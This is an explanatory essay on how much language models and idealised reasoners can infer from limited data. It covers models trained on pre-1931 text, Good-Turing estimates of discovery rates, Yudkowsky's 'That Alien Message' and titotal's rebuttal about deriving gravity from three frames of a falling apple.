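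In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained one model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and another of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing for each. The two did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic, but the model trained on older texts did much worse on factual knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans of old books may account for some of the remaining gap.

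The researchers also showed pairs of such models a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write others. Although both kinds saw the same examples, the models trained on old texts did far worse. Their only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the example enciphered a text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the deciphering program by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model with almost no relevant background could infer something from a handful of examples, but much less than the other model in its pair.

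### Thousands of years of reading

No human analyst has had background knowledge on the scale of those 260 billion tokens. Anthropic assumes an analyst would read 37,000 words in two and a half hours. At that speed, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 4,500 years to read all those tokens, taking a token as three quarters of a word. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which should be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

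When a model names a writer from one page, the page only adds to a very large body of evidence the model already had, so the feat is weak evidence of what it could infer without that knowledge. But background knowledge doesn't explain everything, since the published Enigma messages were available to anyone for nine years before GPT-6 Astra connected two of them.

A model's training texts can also mislead it about subjects they don't cover. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese that gave grammatically flawless but wrong answers, explaining the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty and Bitcoin in terms of the ritual jades of the Zhou.

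Models can nevertheless discover facts that were not in their training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate named after Turing and his wartime colleague Jack Good. The probability that the next item sampled will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 facts in a training set occur only once, about 20% of the facts drawn by further sampling would be missing from the training set.

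A well-calibrated model should therefore devote about 20% of its statements to things it has never seen. Some will be discoveries and others will be false. If even the most plausible of these new statements have only a 50% chance of being true, then

expected discoveries ≤ 50% × 20% = 10% of all statements

and the model will make at least one false statement for each discovery. (This leaves out sampling and calibration errors.)

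To test the theory, the researchers trained models on datasets with different shares of facts that appear only once. The models then had to propose chemical formulas or changes to DNA that matched results published after their knowledge cutoff. Models trained on more of these single-occurrence facts made more discoveries.

The theory they build on also distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones. Anyone who understands decimals can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the two numbers compared. No rule determines that Stephen King's *The Shining* came out in 1977, so a model has to learn it from a source.

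### A message from slow aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was much more optimistic about inference from little data in *That Alien Message* (2008). In this story, stars begin to change brightness one at a time, giving observers on Earth one bit per second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits. They work out from repetitions that the bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, much as Tutte found the length of a Lorenz wheel. Another grid arrives every ten years.

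People in the story are much cleverer than real people and spend each decade testing theories. For example, they show students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. By the third grid, people have worked out much of the physics of a universe with five spatial dimensions. The aliens, who are slow and not very bright, never suspect how much people have learned.

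The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. A few million bits could therefore, in principle, decide between an enormous number of theories.
2. The laws of physics are not very complicated, so a powerful reasoner would find them among the simpler theories.
3. The ideal method is Solomonoff induction, which considers every theory that a computer could run. Each extra bit in a theory's shortest program halves its prior, and Bayes' rule does the rest.
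4. Human scientists come nowhere near this ideal, because they consider few theories and overlook most of the patterns in their data.
5. A superintelligence with a webcam would therefore have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newtonian mechanics. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

The limit in the first step is standard information theory, though Yudkowsky adds that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The format is also easy to find in the story, but Brian McConnell, who wrote a handbook on alien communication, told Science News that a real message might be a database of nested lists or a physics simulation.

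In 2022 a contest tested a small version of the idea. The organiser released a file of numbers generated by repeatedly taking two numbers, x and y, from a queue and adding xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the end. (The program halved large numbers instead.) Readers had two weeks to explain the file but needed only two days. However, the numbers were in a standard computer format that the solvers already knew, and the organiser later regretted using it.

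### What three frames of an apple can show

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied to the claim about the apple, agreeing that a superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames. Two frames of a turning apple could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. Later frames add less because they mostly repeat earlier ones.

In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly approach each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a millionth of a millimetre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

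Several other theories explain the apple's fall equally well. The ground might exert a constant force, the apple might carry an unseen charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. The frames also couldn't show how gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million during a fall of one metre.

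To distinguish between such theories, physicists built equipment that isolated one effect at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance, shielded from the wind. titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

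Readers defended Yudkowsky in several ways:

- **The claim is weaker than titotal's version of it.** Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, whereas titotal argued against its assigning the theory a fairly high probability.
- **General relativity may be simple.** To a reasoner fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, it might need no more bits than Newton's theory. titotal answered that it seems natural only to somebody who already has evidence for special relativity.
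- **A picture contains more than motion.** Light bends in drops of water, and a world with apples and cameras needs laws that allow chemistry and life. titotal replied that a webcam records only three colour values at each point, too few to reconstruct the spectrum of the light.
- **The frames contain far more bits than the laws.** The laws might fit into a kilobyte, while a few images can fill megabytes. Another reader pointed out that a full explanation must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes many more bits than the laws do.

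Separating the prior from the evidence resolves much of this disagreement. If two theories predict every visible detail equally well, their likelihood ratio is one. Suppose that general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. Solomonoff's rule then makes it about a millionth as probable as Newton's theory before any evidence, and that ratio is the same after three frames or three million. A superintelligence might well have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, as Yudkowsky wrote, but it would be there because of the prior rather than the footage of the apple.

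Experiments with real programs have had mixed results. According to BBC Science Focus, a program at Cornell University derived Newton's second law in 2009 from data on a swinging pendulum, and another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out the laws of several simulated worlds in 2018 from a bouncing ball. In both cases people had chosen a simple system that would show the law clearly.

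Broader models have done worse at this. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong.

The article also describes a model that Michael Hla trained only on texts from before 1900. Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation, but it failed most of the time.

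*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity. Einstein had too few observations to generalise the theory from them and could not have deduced its axioms, so Zahavy concludes that the theory required a creative leap that language models cannot make.

That conclusion looks too strong after the mathematical results of 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, which Mullainathan called a real conceptual advance. Uzunoglu and colleagues also mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But a mathematical proof needs no observations, so these results can't show how well AI would choose between physical theories based on three frames.

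### Three claims to keep apart

The story makes it easy to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- People waste most of the information in their data.
- A better reasoner needs less data.
- A reasoner with no knowledge of people could recover particular facts about them.

There is plenty of evidence that people waste information. The British research section made no progress on Lorenz for months, although it had far more keystream than it needed. The Cyphral Distich went unsolved for over a century despite its ample redundancy.

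The feats only partly support the claim that a better reasoner needs less data. AI models have solved messages that people couldn't solve from the same ciphertext, but the models also had more knowledge and faster computers than most of those people. Better reasoning also can't supply information that a message doesn't contain, which is why the hint about spies helped Bean and Helm with their two short Playfair messages.

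None of the feats tests whether a reasoner who knew nothing about people could recover particular facts about them, because the analysts were all either people or models trained on what people had written. A webcam's three colour channels might reveal something general about how its makers' eyes work, just as the four groups of bits in Yudkowsky's story made people think that the aliens saw four primary colours. But a name or a home address is an arbitrary fact. An apple falls in the same way whoever owns the tree, so the frames don't favour one possible owner over another. Even in the story, people begin to work out the aliens' psychology only after thousands of years of frames, which show the aliens moving objects and making signs.
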